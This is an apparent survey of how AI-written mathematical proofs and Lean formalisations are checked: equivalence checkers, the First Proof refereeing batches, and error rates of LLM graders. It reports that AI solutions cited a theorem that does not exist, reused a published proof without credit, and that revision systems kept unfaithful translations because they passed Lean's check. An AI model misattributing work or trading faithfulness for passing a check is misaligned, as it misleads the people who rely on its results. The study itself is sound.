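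To test ASSESS, seven people with mathematical backgrounds labelled 1,247 pairs of statements as equivalent or not. ASSESS agreed with them on 70.16 percent of the 831 pairs from miniF2F and 67.31 percent of the 416 from ProofNet. The published rates imply that 614 of the miniF2F pairs were equivalent, so a rule that called every pair equivalent would have agreed with the labels on 73.9 percent of them. Cohen's kappa is a fairer measure because it corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. ASSESS scored 0.35 on miniF2F and 0.30 on ProofNet. These values are a little optimistic because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best kappa on the same pairs.

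They also tested BEq, the predecessor of BEq+, which uses a language model to help with the derivations. Its kappa was slightly lower, at 0.29 and 0.28, but it accepted only 5 of the 389 pairs that were not equivalent, while ASSESS accepted 150. BEq is therefore the better choice for keeping faulty statements out of a benchmark. A similarity score is more useful for finding translations that are nearly right and worth repairing.

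### Testing a theorem by its consequences

Programmers often test a function by running the code that depends on it. In *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, Kim, Han and Hwang (2026) test theorems the same way. They remove a theorem from a Lean project, have a model write it again from an English description, and recompile the later theorems that depend on it. The model's version passes only if all of them still compile. For example, if the description asks for a + b = b + a and the model proves a + b = a + b, its theorem compiles, but a later proof that needs to swap two terms fails.

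Their benchmark has 2,206 problems from five Lean projects, with an average of 41 dependent theorems each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 80.3 percent of its theorems compiling and 38.9 percent passing the test. On a harder subset of 389 problems, 68.3 percent of GPT-5's theorems compiled and 3.4 percent passed.

Kim and colleagues treat every failure as an error of meaning, which probably overstates the problem. A later proof that supplies `0 < n` breaks if the rewritten theorem expects `n ≠ 0`, even though the new statement is faithful. More dependent theorems make the test stricter about meaning, but they create more chances for a harmless change of form to break a proof. Kim and colleagues checked ten of the English descriptions by hand and found no errors, but that check did not cover the verdicts, so the test's agreement with human judgement is unknown.

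They acknowledge that passing the test doesn't guarantee that the formal statement matches the theorem, and that the test can't be used on a theorem that no other theorem depends on. This excludes most benchmark problems. Only 12 problems in the benchmarks they examined had enough dependent theorems to qualify.

### Checking against the English text

A newly posed theorem has neither an approved Lean version nor later results that depend on it. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, therefore compare the translation with the English source. They use eight checks. Four read the proof assistant's output for errors in syntax, types and file structure, and for anything else it reports. The others mainly rely on a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to judge whether:

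- every symbol stands for a concept in the source or the library;
- each formal statement matches its source sentence;
- every claim in the source appears in the translation;
- the conclusion follows from the premises and steps.

Measured against human labels, the check that formal statements match their theorems missed 9.8 percent of the unfaithful statements on miniF2F and 73.3 percent on ProofNet. Its overall agreement with the human labels on ProofNet was still 90.5 percent, but the published rates imply that only about 12 percent of the statements there were unfaithful, so approving every statement would have given about 88 percent agreement.

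The error rates below express each method's results in the same terms. The rates for BEq, BEq+ and ASSESS are derived from their published results. The samples differ, so only large differences between the rates mean much.

| Check | Sample | Faithful translations rejected (%) | Unfaithful translations accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | ProofNetVerif | 52 | 0.4 |
| BEq | miniF2F pairs | 54 | 2 |
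| BEq | ProofNet pairs | 67 | 0.6 |
| ASSESS | miniF2F pairs | 31 | 27 |
| ASSESS | ProofNet pairs | 18 | 53 |
| Language model comparing statement with source | miniF2F | 5 | 10 |
| Language model comparing statement with source | ProofNet | 0.6 | 73 |

Xu and colleagues also use their checks to improve translations. When a translation fails a check, a model revises the part that caused the failure, for up to five rounds. They prove that an extra check can make the result worse. Suppose the system returns a correct translation for 70 of 100 problems and a wrong one for 10. If a new check wrongly rejects 5 percent of the correct translations, 3.5 of them go back for revision. Those could all come out wrong, so the number of wrong translations could rise from 10 to 13.5. If the check also misses 70 percent of the original wrong translations, at least 7 will remain.

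Giving priority to code that compiles can also make translations less faithful. Xu and colleagues traced five cases in Lean where a revision turned a faithful translation into an unfaithful one. The system kept three of those revisions because they improved the result of Lean's check, two of them despite a warning from the language model.

### Combining the checks in FormalMATH

In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used a series of filters to build a benchmark of 5,560 Lean statements, from school Olympiad problems to undergraduate theorems. Several models translated each problem into Lean many times, and the researchers discarded the versions that did not compile. A panel of general-purpose language models then translated the rest back into English and compared them with the original problems. A statement passed only if every model on the panel judged that it matched the original.

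Next, a theorem prover tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement. This step would catch `no_hypothesis`, whose negation follows from n = 0. It can't catch `impossible_hypothesis` or `wrong_product`, because both are true. (An evaluator can check for vacuous statements by having a prover try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone.) Finally, 12 experts at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists read the statements that were left.

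Compilation left 92.4 percent of the original statements, the vote about 32 percent, the attempted disproofs 30.1 percent, and the expert review 21.7 percent. The experts thus kept 72.09 percent of the statements that had passed every automatic filter and rejected more than a quarter. The paper's abstract describes the 72.09 percent as the share retained before manual review, but the breakdown shows that it is the share that survived the review.

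The filters probably also removed many faithful statements, and a larger share from some sources than from others. The panel agreed unanimously on about 30 percent of high-school competition problems but on only 4.63 percent of those from HardMath, an undergraduate collection. A benchmark built this way will contain too many theorems that are easy to translate.

### Accepted proofs at scale

Left to Solve, a website that opened in France in November 2026, invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems. According to its homepage, "A proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts." On 26 November, the site listed 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939 had a Lean statement. Lean had accepted 368 proofs, described on the site as "mostly of known results", and the site's count of solved open problems was zero.

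The number of accepted proofs then grew quickly, and press reports treated them as solutions. On 29 November, Kommersant's *Во Франции запустили платформу Left to Solve для решения 60 тыс. задач* (2026) reported verified solutions to almost 2,000 problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* gave a higher figure. But according to Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a blog post of 2 December, someone still had to decide what thousands of accepted proofs had established, and many were already classified as addressing the wrong question.

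A count of accepted proofs on such a site therefore mixes solved problems with known results and faulty statements. It can also include variants, such as the "weaker" version of Erdős problem 366 that the site lists separately. A proof of that version could be a real result without settling the original problem.

The same question applies to much more prominent work. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42 percent of them with a complete Lean proof. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. A month after that, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, counted 722 papers in the release, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Although the proofs may all be of the right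 theorems, the post reported that nobody had systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs.

### Why people still have to read the statement

An automatic check has to replace the meaning of the English theorem with something a program can use: an approved Lean statement, a set of later proofs, or a language model's reading. Any of these can be wrong. Even when both statements are in Lean, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one follows from the other.

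The English text may also leave a hypothesis implicit. A vector space is a module whose scalars form a field, so "every vector space has a basis" becomes "every module has a basis" if that hypothesis is lost, and the second claim is false. In Lean, the difference can be as small as writing `Ring` instead of `Field`. In *Objects without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven language models rewrote theorems from specialised into more general terms, and 60.6 percent of the rewrites covered more objects than the original. These rewrites were in English, so the figure isn't an error rate for Lean translation. But a check that translates Lean back into English, like FormalMATH's, could lose hypotheses in the same way.

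Someone who knows the subject can fill in what the text leaves out and ask what its author must have meant, as Snyder did with problem 123. Reviewers can also try particular values. At n = 3 the product in the example should be 12, but `wrong_product` gives 10. Trying n = 0 reveals the error in `no_hypothesis`, and looking for an n that satisfies the hypotheses reveals the error in `impossible_hypothesis`. For an unfamiliar definition, a reviewer can ask for short Lean proofs that it holds for a standard example and fails for a standard non-example.

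Reviewing formal statements is affordable because each statement needs review only once, however many proofs models submit. Expert review for FormalMATH cost $6.89 per statement. On lean-eval, Lean's public leaderboard, people review each new problem before it enters the benchmark, and comparator then checks the solutions automatically. Lean-eval also favours problems that need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib's, so there is little code to review.

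Reviewers make mistakes too, as the 118 faulty ProofNet statements show. A second reviewer who works from the original theorem, without seeing the first reviewer's notes, should catch some of these mistakes. Publishing the formal statements lets outsiders find others. An evaluator who corrects a statement has to recheck every proof that a model submitted for the old version.

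## How do mathematicians grade proofs written by AI?

A proof in ordinary English has no kernel to check it, so a reader has to judge both what it claims and whether every step holds. Mathematicians were doing this long before AI, with olympiad graders giving marks and journals asking experts for a verdict.

### Marks out of seven

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7. Graders follow a marking scheme, which lists the points to give or deduct for particular parts of a proof. For the theorem that n(n+1) is never a perfect square for a positive integer n, a scheme might give 2 points for the idea of comparing n(n+1) with n² and (n+1)², 2 for each inequality, and 1 for the conclusion.

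A student who used Barbeau's argument about common divisors would score nothing on that list, so the scheme needs a second list. The second list might give 2 points for showing that two positive squares never differ by 1, 3 for noticing that n and n+1 have no common divisor except 1, and 2 for deducing that both would have to be squares if their product were a square. Graders usually award the higher of the two totals, not the sum. The invalid argument that n(n+1) is not a square because n and n+1 cannot both be squares would earn 2 points out of 7.

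Evaluators of AI often use this scale because it distinguishes a model that has half an argument from one that has nothing. But graders need to know the likely routes to a proof in advance, which is realistic for competition problems but much less so for research. Journals instead send a research paper to a few specialists, who recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it.

### First Proof's first two batches

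First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, applies journal-style refereeing to AI-written proofs. The project began informally in February 2026, when *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from its authors' unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could try the questions for a week, and nobody formally graded the results.

OpenAI appeared to have five correct proofs and Google DeepMind six, although experts disagreed about one of DeepMind's, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The best public models had managed only two in the organisers' own tests. The companies may have had better models or harnesses, but the organisers could not rule out human help. Harvard FAS reported that the organisers also found some of the solutions nearly impossible to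 vet.

The second batch, which ended in June, had a much stricter procedure (*First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Mathematicians supplied problems they had already solved, with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and another expert refereed each proof. The mathematicians then tried their problems on several leading models. The organisers dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly.

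First Proof ran the four competing systems itself, with one attempt per problem, a 24-hour limit and no human help. It gave the 39 solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written them. Thirty specialists refereed the solutions over two days at Harvard, with two or three assigned to each. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

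Each solution received one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. A gap in a proof counted as minor if the referee was so confident a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the repair.

Under a literal reading of this rule, the invalid argument about n and n+1 could pass, because it lacks only the fact that the two numbers have no common divisor except 1, which any mathematician could add. The olympiad scheme above gives the same argument 2 points out of 7, and Lean's kernel would reject it. A framework that accepts verdicts from several kinds of grader therefore has to record the standard used for each verdict.

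These were the editors' final verdicts:

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems received passing grades on seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil and UCLA Moonshot are harnesses that academic teams built around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. UCLA Moonshot passed the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, but cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed six and submitted nothing for another because of errors in OpenAI's service. Technical faults also disrupted the run of Momus, a Princeton harness built on a Google model.

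Unlike an answer key, referees can pass a correct answer that differs from the known one, as they did with one of ProofCouncil's. The problem asks for which probabilities p an inequality about weighted coin flips always holds. The human authors had only a partial answer, a proof for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for other values, including every p of the form 1/k, and found counterexamples for nearly all p above 1/3. Its answer was also incomplete, but all three referees judged the mathematics correct and new, and recommended minor revisions.

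### Negative marks in the third batch

The third batch came out on 14 October 2026, with ten new problems whose known proofs were at most 12 pages long. About thirty referees again worked without knowing which system had written each solution. They now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (how clearly the solution is written) and attribution (whether it credits the work it relies on), according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

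Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1. A wrong proof could score below 0, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored 0. A solution counted as correct if its referees' average was at least 0.5, so scores of 1 and 0 would just pass, but 1, 1 and −1 would fail.

| System | Models used | Problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Mainly GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
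| GPT-6 Astra | On its own | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof introduced the penalty so that systems would submit nothing rather than a wrong proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the penalty also accounts for the burden of reading a bad proof. When a proof would receive either the highest or the lowest score, a system gains on average by submitting it only if the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

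According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege, which Anthropic supplied, declined five of the ten problems. Its three correct solutions therefore came from only five submissions. The number of correct solutions would be the same if Siege had also sent the referees five wrong proofs, so the average correctness score is a better measure for anyone who cares about wasted reading time.

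First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, GPT-6 Astra's $36 and Humanize's about $2,000. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, at an extra cost of over $900 each. A harness doesn't always help. MerLean also used Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra alone, though a gap of that size on ten problems could be chance.

Humanize was the only system with an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Every solution it submitted had major errors, and reviewers thought the system was generally weaker than the best model of December 2025. Humanize used one model in one harness, so its result is weak evidence about other open-weight systems. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027.

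First Proof also reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if the problem it lost to technical errors counts as solved. Either way, a rise of two would be weak evidence of progress, because both the problems and the scoring rules had changed. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the batches for the same reason.

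### How far experts agree

The editors' summaries from June describe a few disagreements between neighbouring verdicts. One referee called a solution essentially flawless while another wanted minor revisions, and the referees of a different solution debated whether it needed major revisions or should be rejected. Neither dispute affected whether the solution passed. But some answers were close to the pass mark, so *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave ProofCouncil's score as six or seven and ChatGPT's as four or five. The referees also worked in the same building and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, so they may have agreed more than they would have if they had worked alone.

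*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea et al., 2026) measured agreement more directly. Five models each wrote proofs for 11 graduate problems in graph theory, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step. Three experienced university graders had a reference solution for each problem and did not know which model wrote each proof. They scored every proof 0, 0.5 or 1, then separately judged whether it was correct.

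| Pair of graders | Cohen's kappa, plain prompt | Cohen's kappa, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The graders agreed more often than the kappas might suggest. They accepted about a quarter of the plain-prompt proofs, so two of them would agree about 63 percent of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.68 means they agreed on roughly 88 percent. With only 55 proofs per prompt, each kappa is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so the differences between pairs of graders may not mean much. The thirteen judges of the Open Proof Corpus agreed on 90.4 percent of the proofs they marked twice. That would be a kappa of about 0.8 if 43 percent of those proofs were correct, as in the whole corpus.

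Part of the disagreement in GTBench comes from partial credit. Each grader decided alone whether a proof worth 0.5 should count as correct, so two graders could see the same gap and record opposite verdicts. A finer scale gives more room for disagreement, as happened with the four-point marks in IMProofBench.

The graders also reported that they struggled to find the main argument in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's long proofs, which averaged 3,976 words with the plain prompt and 7,611 with the other. GPT-5's proofs averaged 243 and 310 words. A page limit, such as the 12 pages that First Proof allowed in June, is an easy way to make grading more reliable.

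### Why AI errors are hard to spot

Referees can agree and still be wrong if they all miss the same error, and AI-written proofs make errors easier to miss. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the AI solutions tended to give routine steps in great detail and cover the hardest ones only briefly, often with a citation or a phrase such as "standard arguments". After checking three pages of careful algebra, a referee may be inclined to trust the next sentence.

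The errors were often in the citations. In one solution on metric geometry, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that would have settled the question immediately and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. Another of its solutions, about an equation with random noise, cited a real result but claimed it held everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere. That difference was the whole difficulty of the problem, and the editors thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

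The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose a proof cites "the standard fact that if a product of two positive integers is a square, then both factors are squares". The real fact also requires that the two factors have no common divisor greater than 1, and a reader who only half remembers it could easily miss the omission.

Referees also can't rely on fluency as a sign of understanding, as they do with human authors. A person who uses advanced terms fluently has usually understood them, so a referee can read some passages quickly. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the models made mistakes no human who knew the terminology would make. According to the same article, the models also sometimes make a crucial error within a tedious calculation, where it is easy to miss.

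Nobody knows how many errors First Proof's referees missed. As Howlett notes, they had two days for work that usually takes half a year or more. First Proof also did not test them with solutions containing planted errors. It publishes every solution and referee report, so other specialists can find mistakes later, but reusing the problems properly requires new referees. When *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested another system on the third batch, a language model only compared the results with the published answers and did not review the proofs.

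### Exposition and attribution

A correct proof can still be unpleasant to read. One solution in June used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Another explained the obvious identity (d−1)−b = d−b−1. A referee said that a third followed the human proof "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". All three passed, because First Proof had told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations were.

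Attribution was worse. Three systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz about a variant of the paper Möbius band, and all three closely followed his published proof of a related theorem. Two reused even its labels for points and lines but did not cite it. The third cited it only as background. The editors said a journal would have flagged one of these solutions as plagiarism if a human had written it.

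When reviewers gave each solution a single verdict, "minor revisions" could mean a small mathematical gap or a serious failure to give credit. In the third batch, they scored correctness, citations and exposition separately. They found the citations adequate in 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's, so ProofCouncil's advantage in attribution was at least as large as its advantage in correctness. ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four solutions, but about a third of its solutions had negative average scores.

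### The quality of Lean proofs

Lean proofs differ in quality too. At least two maintainers review every contribution to Mathlib, and a surge of AI-assisted submissions has made the wait longer, according to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026). Caldwell (2026), in *ProofJudge*, tested whether language models could take over some of this reviewing. A model with access to the library scores a proof from 1 to 10 on each of five qualities:

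- its use of results already in the library;
- its use of suitable automatic tactics;
- the clarity of its structure;
- the quality of the theorem statement;
- its adherence to Mathlib's conventions.

Caldwell took 218 theorems and definitions that had changed substantially during review and had each model score the first and final versions separately. A model agreed with the human reviewers if it scored the final version higher. Six models did so in 63.5 to 80.8 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50 percent. In one case, every model scored the final version higher in every run because the first version rebuilt a result already in Mathlib, which the final version replaced with one line.

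Individual scores are too noisy to rely on. Running a model again reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 5, may have had an advantage because Caldwell used it to choose the test cases. Since each comparison is between two versions of the same code, the results don't show that a model can rank proofs of different theorems.

Mathlib's style is also only one standard for judging proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proofs are longer than Mathlib's, state more intermediate claims and leave more hypotheses unused. Compared with Lean code that people had written for research projects, OpenAI's proofs differed noticeably only in stating more intermediate claims. Much of the apparent difference between AI and human proofs may therefore come from the editing that shortens proofs before Mathlib accepts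 them.

### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Terence Tao posted on his blog on 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists criticised the use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving one used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn it. The solution was a "tool and proxy" for understanding. If companies produce solutions quickly and without proper write-ups, the number of solved problems can grow without a matching gain in understanding.

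Cohn (2026) adds in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding often don't know which question they need answered, so mathematics cannot simply supply answers on request. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists. He argued that ideas of proof and understanding have changed before, as with computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully. He suggested that mathematicians could work together to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

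Nguyen may be right that understanding can come later, but a correctness score doesn't measure whether it has. That is a problem if people treat the score as a measure of mathematical research as a whole, but not if they want to know whether a model can prove theorems. In June, First Proof's referees also assessed exposition and novelty, which are closer to what the medallists value. However, much of research consists of finding good conjectures and definitions, and Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing that.

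## How often are LLM graders wrong?

Experts are too slow and expensive to read every proof that models produce, so evaluators often use an LLM grader, a language model that judges whether a proof is correct or how many points it earns. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, paid about 16 cents per olympiad proof to grade with Claude Opus 4.7 and less than a fifth of a cent with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. To find out how far to trust a grader, researchers give it proofs that experts have already marked and compare the verdicts.

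### Four measures of agreement

Suppose experts and an LLM grader mark the same 100 proofs, giving 2 for a complete proof, 1 for partial progress and 0 for anything less. These results are made up:

| | Grader gives 0 | Grader gives 1 | Grader gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts give 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Experts give 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Experts give 2 | 0 | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 5 | 14 | 81 | 100 |

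If only a score of 2 counts as a pass, the experts and the grader both pass 63 proofs and both fail 12, so raw agreement is 75 percent.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance. The experts pass 70 percent of the proofs and the grader passes 81 percent. If the grader handed out its passes at random, the two would still agree on 0.70 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.19 = 62.4 percent of the proofs, so

kappa = (0.75 − 0.624) / (1 − 0.624) = 0.34.

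Quadratic weighted kappa uses the whole scale and weights each disagreement by the square of the difference between the two marks, so confusing 0 with 2 counts four times as much as confusing 0 with 1. The weighted sum of the disagreements in the table is 42, while random marking with the same totals for each mark would give 74.8 on average. The weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 42/74.8 = 0.44.

Balanced F1 combines the share of valid proofs that the grader accepts (63 of 70, or 90 percent) with the share of invalid proofs that it rejects (12 of 30, or 40 percent). It is their harmonic mean:

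balanced F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.55.

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a grader that accepts many bad proofs scores low even if it also accepts most good ones. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) uses this measure when both kinds of error matter. Some researchers prefer balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of the two shares, which is 65 percent here.

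A grader that accepted 18 of the 30 invalid proofs in a set of 100 still agreed with the experts 75 percent of the time. A grader that passed everything would reach 70 percent, with a kappa and a balanced F1 of 0. A stricter grader that accepts 51 of the 70 valid proofs and rejects 24 of the 30 invalid ones would also reach 75 percent, but with a kappa of 0.47 and a balanced F1 of 0.76. Raw agreement makes lenient graders look better when most proofs are valid, as they are here, and harsh graders look better when most are invalid. In one of Grayzel's samples, failing every proof would give 71.5 percent agreement.

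### Olympiad proofs in 2025

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides an early baseline. Its IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 AI-written solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems, each with an expert's mark from 0 to 7. Each model received only the problem and the solution, and graded the solution as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The four groups were about equal in size, so guessing would give about 25 percent accuracy. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 54.0 percent. Gemini Deep Think had the smallest average error, at 18.4 percent of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7.

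The same paper reports correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between automatic and human grades. These can coexist with 54 percent accuracy partly because they compare each model's average over 30 problems, so some errors on individual proofs cancel. The grader in that test also had a reference solution and marking guidelines. In addition, correlation is unaffected by uniform leniency: a grader that gave every proof one point more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. An LLM grader can therefore rank models well and still be unreliable on any one proof.

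### University-level proofs in QEDBench

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on more advanced mathematics. Five models each attempted 272 problems in ten fields, from late undergraduate to early graduate level, producing more than 1,300 proofs. A team of 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Seven LLM graders then marked the proofs from all five models, which makes it possible to tell whether high marks come from a lenient grader or a strong prover.

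The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs, where a pass is a score of at least 0.9. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent, including 74.8 percent of the proofs that the experts failed. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2 percent was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6 percent of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3 percent of those they passed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the best grader overall, passed 38.0 percent of the proofs that the experts failed.

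Those results are for marking instructions that allowed standard graduate-level theorems. The graders also marked every proof under course-specific instructions, which told them to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation. The balanced F1 scores in this table follow from the published error rates:

| Grader, course-specific instructions | Raw agreement (%) | Invalid proofs accepted (%) | Valid proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1 |
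|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.7 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6 | 34.4 | 11.0 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5 | 41.5 | 7.9 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4 | 80.6 | 39.4 | 10.1 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9 | 72.1 | 3.4 | 0.43 |

Llama 4 Maverick is only seven points behind the leaders on raw agreement, even though it accepted nearly three quarters of the invalid proofs. DeepSeek-V3 scores lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on agreement but slightly higher on balanced F1.

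The change of instructions made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's false-positive rate fell by less than four points, and its correlation with the experts' marks went from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that graders mostly follow their own idea of a good proof, whatever the instructions. The correlation is poor evidence for this, because the experts marked only under the first set of instructions, so even a grader that followed the course rules perfectly would have moved away from their marks. The experiment does suggest that stricter wording alone won't stop graders from being too lenient.

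Grading errors also varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average mark was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4 marked 0.15 below the experts and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 below, apparently because the models penalized proofs for omitting routine steps that specialists leave implicit. Gonzalez and colleagues describe graders as lenient in discrete mathematics and harsh in continuous analysis.

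Part of that pattern may come from differences in proof quality. Models did very well in complex analysis, and where experts give nearly full marks, a grader can't overscore by much. Graders could overscore far more in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3 percent of the problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only 9.1 percent. Comparing false-positive rates by field would show whether graders are really worse at checking combinatorics.

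### Invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench

For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam problems, separating fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. LLM graders had to decide whether each proof was valid and explain why. Another language model compared their explanations with the experts' notes, and it agreed with people on these comparisons 96.7 percent of the time.

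| Grader | Invalid proofs accepted (%) | Valid proofs rejected (%) | Balanced F1, verdict only (%) | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 26.7 | 21.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4 | 21.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1 | 17.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0 | 6.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1 | 3.6 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3 | 4.8 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

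When reasons counted as well as verdicts, the best score was 65.1 percent. The main weakness was in rejecting invalid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3 percent of them but gave a sound reason for only 55.1 percent. Its other rejections were correct but did not properly identify the error. That matters little for a pass rate, but it would mislead a researcher trying to repair the proof.

These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues had a model check each candidate proof several times and kept only the proofs on which its verdicts conflicted, which left out the easy cases.

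Models that write good proofs do not always grade proofs well. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the second-best undergraduate proofs in the study but accepted 62 percent of the invalid proofs it graded. Kong and colleagues tested both skills on 31 qualifying-exam problems. Better provers tended to reject more of the invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but also more of the valid ones. The correlation between proving and overall grading was only 0.21.

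### Four kinds of error

Most false positives occur when the grader misses a gap in the proof. Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in AdvancedMathBench, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a calculation mistake, and 25 were incomplete or referred to earlier steps incorrectly. A proof has a gap of this kind if, for example, it argues that n(n+1) is not a square because n and n+1 cannot both be squares.

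A proof can also assume a theorem that amounts to the claim. Erdős and Selfridge proved in 1975 that no product of two or more consecutive positive integers is a perfect power. A response that cites this theorem settles the question about n(n+1) in one line, but skips the proof it was supposed to give. Gonzalez and colleagues describe a similar failure on a graph theory problem, where models assumed the correspondence they were supposed to establish. Experts deducted many marks for such shortcuts, while LLM graders tended to accept them.

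Graders can also reward polished presentation. The invalid argument about n and n+1 might score higher if a model set it out as two numbered lemmas with displayed formulas. In QEDBench, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave higher marks to proofs with denser LaTeX, the code that mathematicians use to typeset formulas, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. The correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16, so density accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in marks, and better proofs may simply contain more formulas. Graders also often described a serious flaw and then passed the proof anyway, which is stronger evidence that something other than logic affects the mark.

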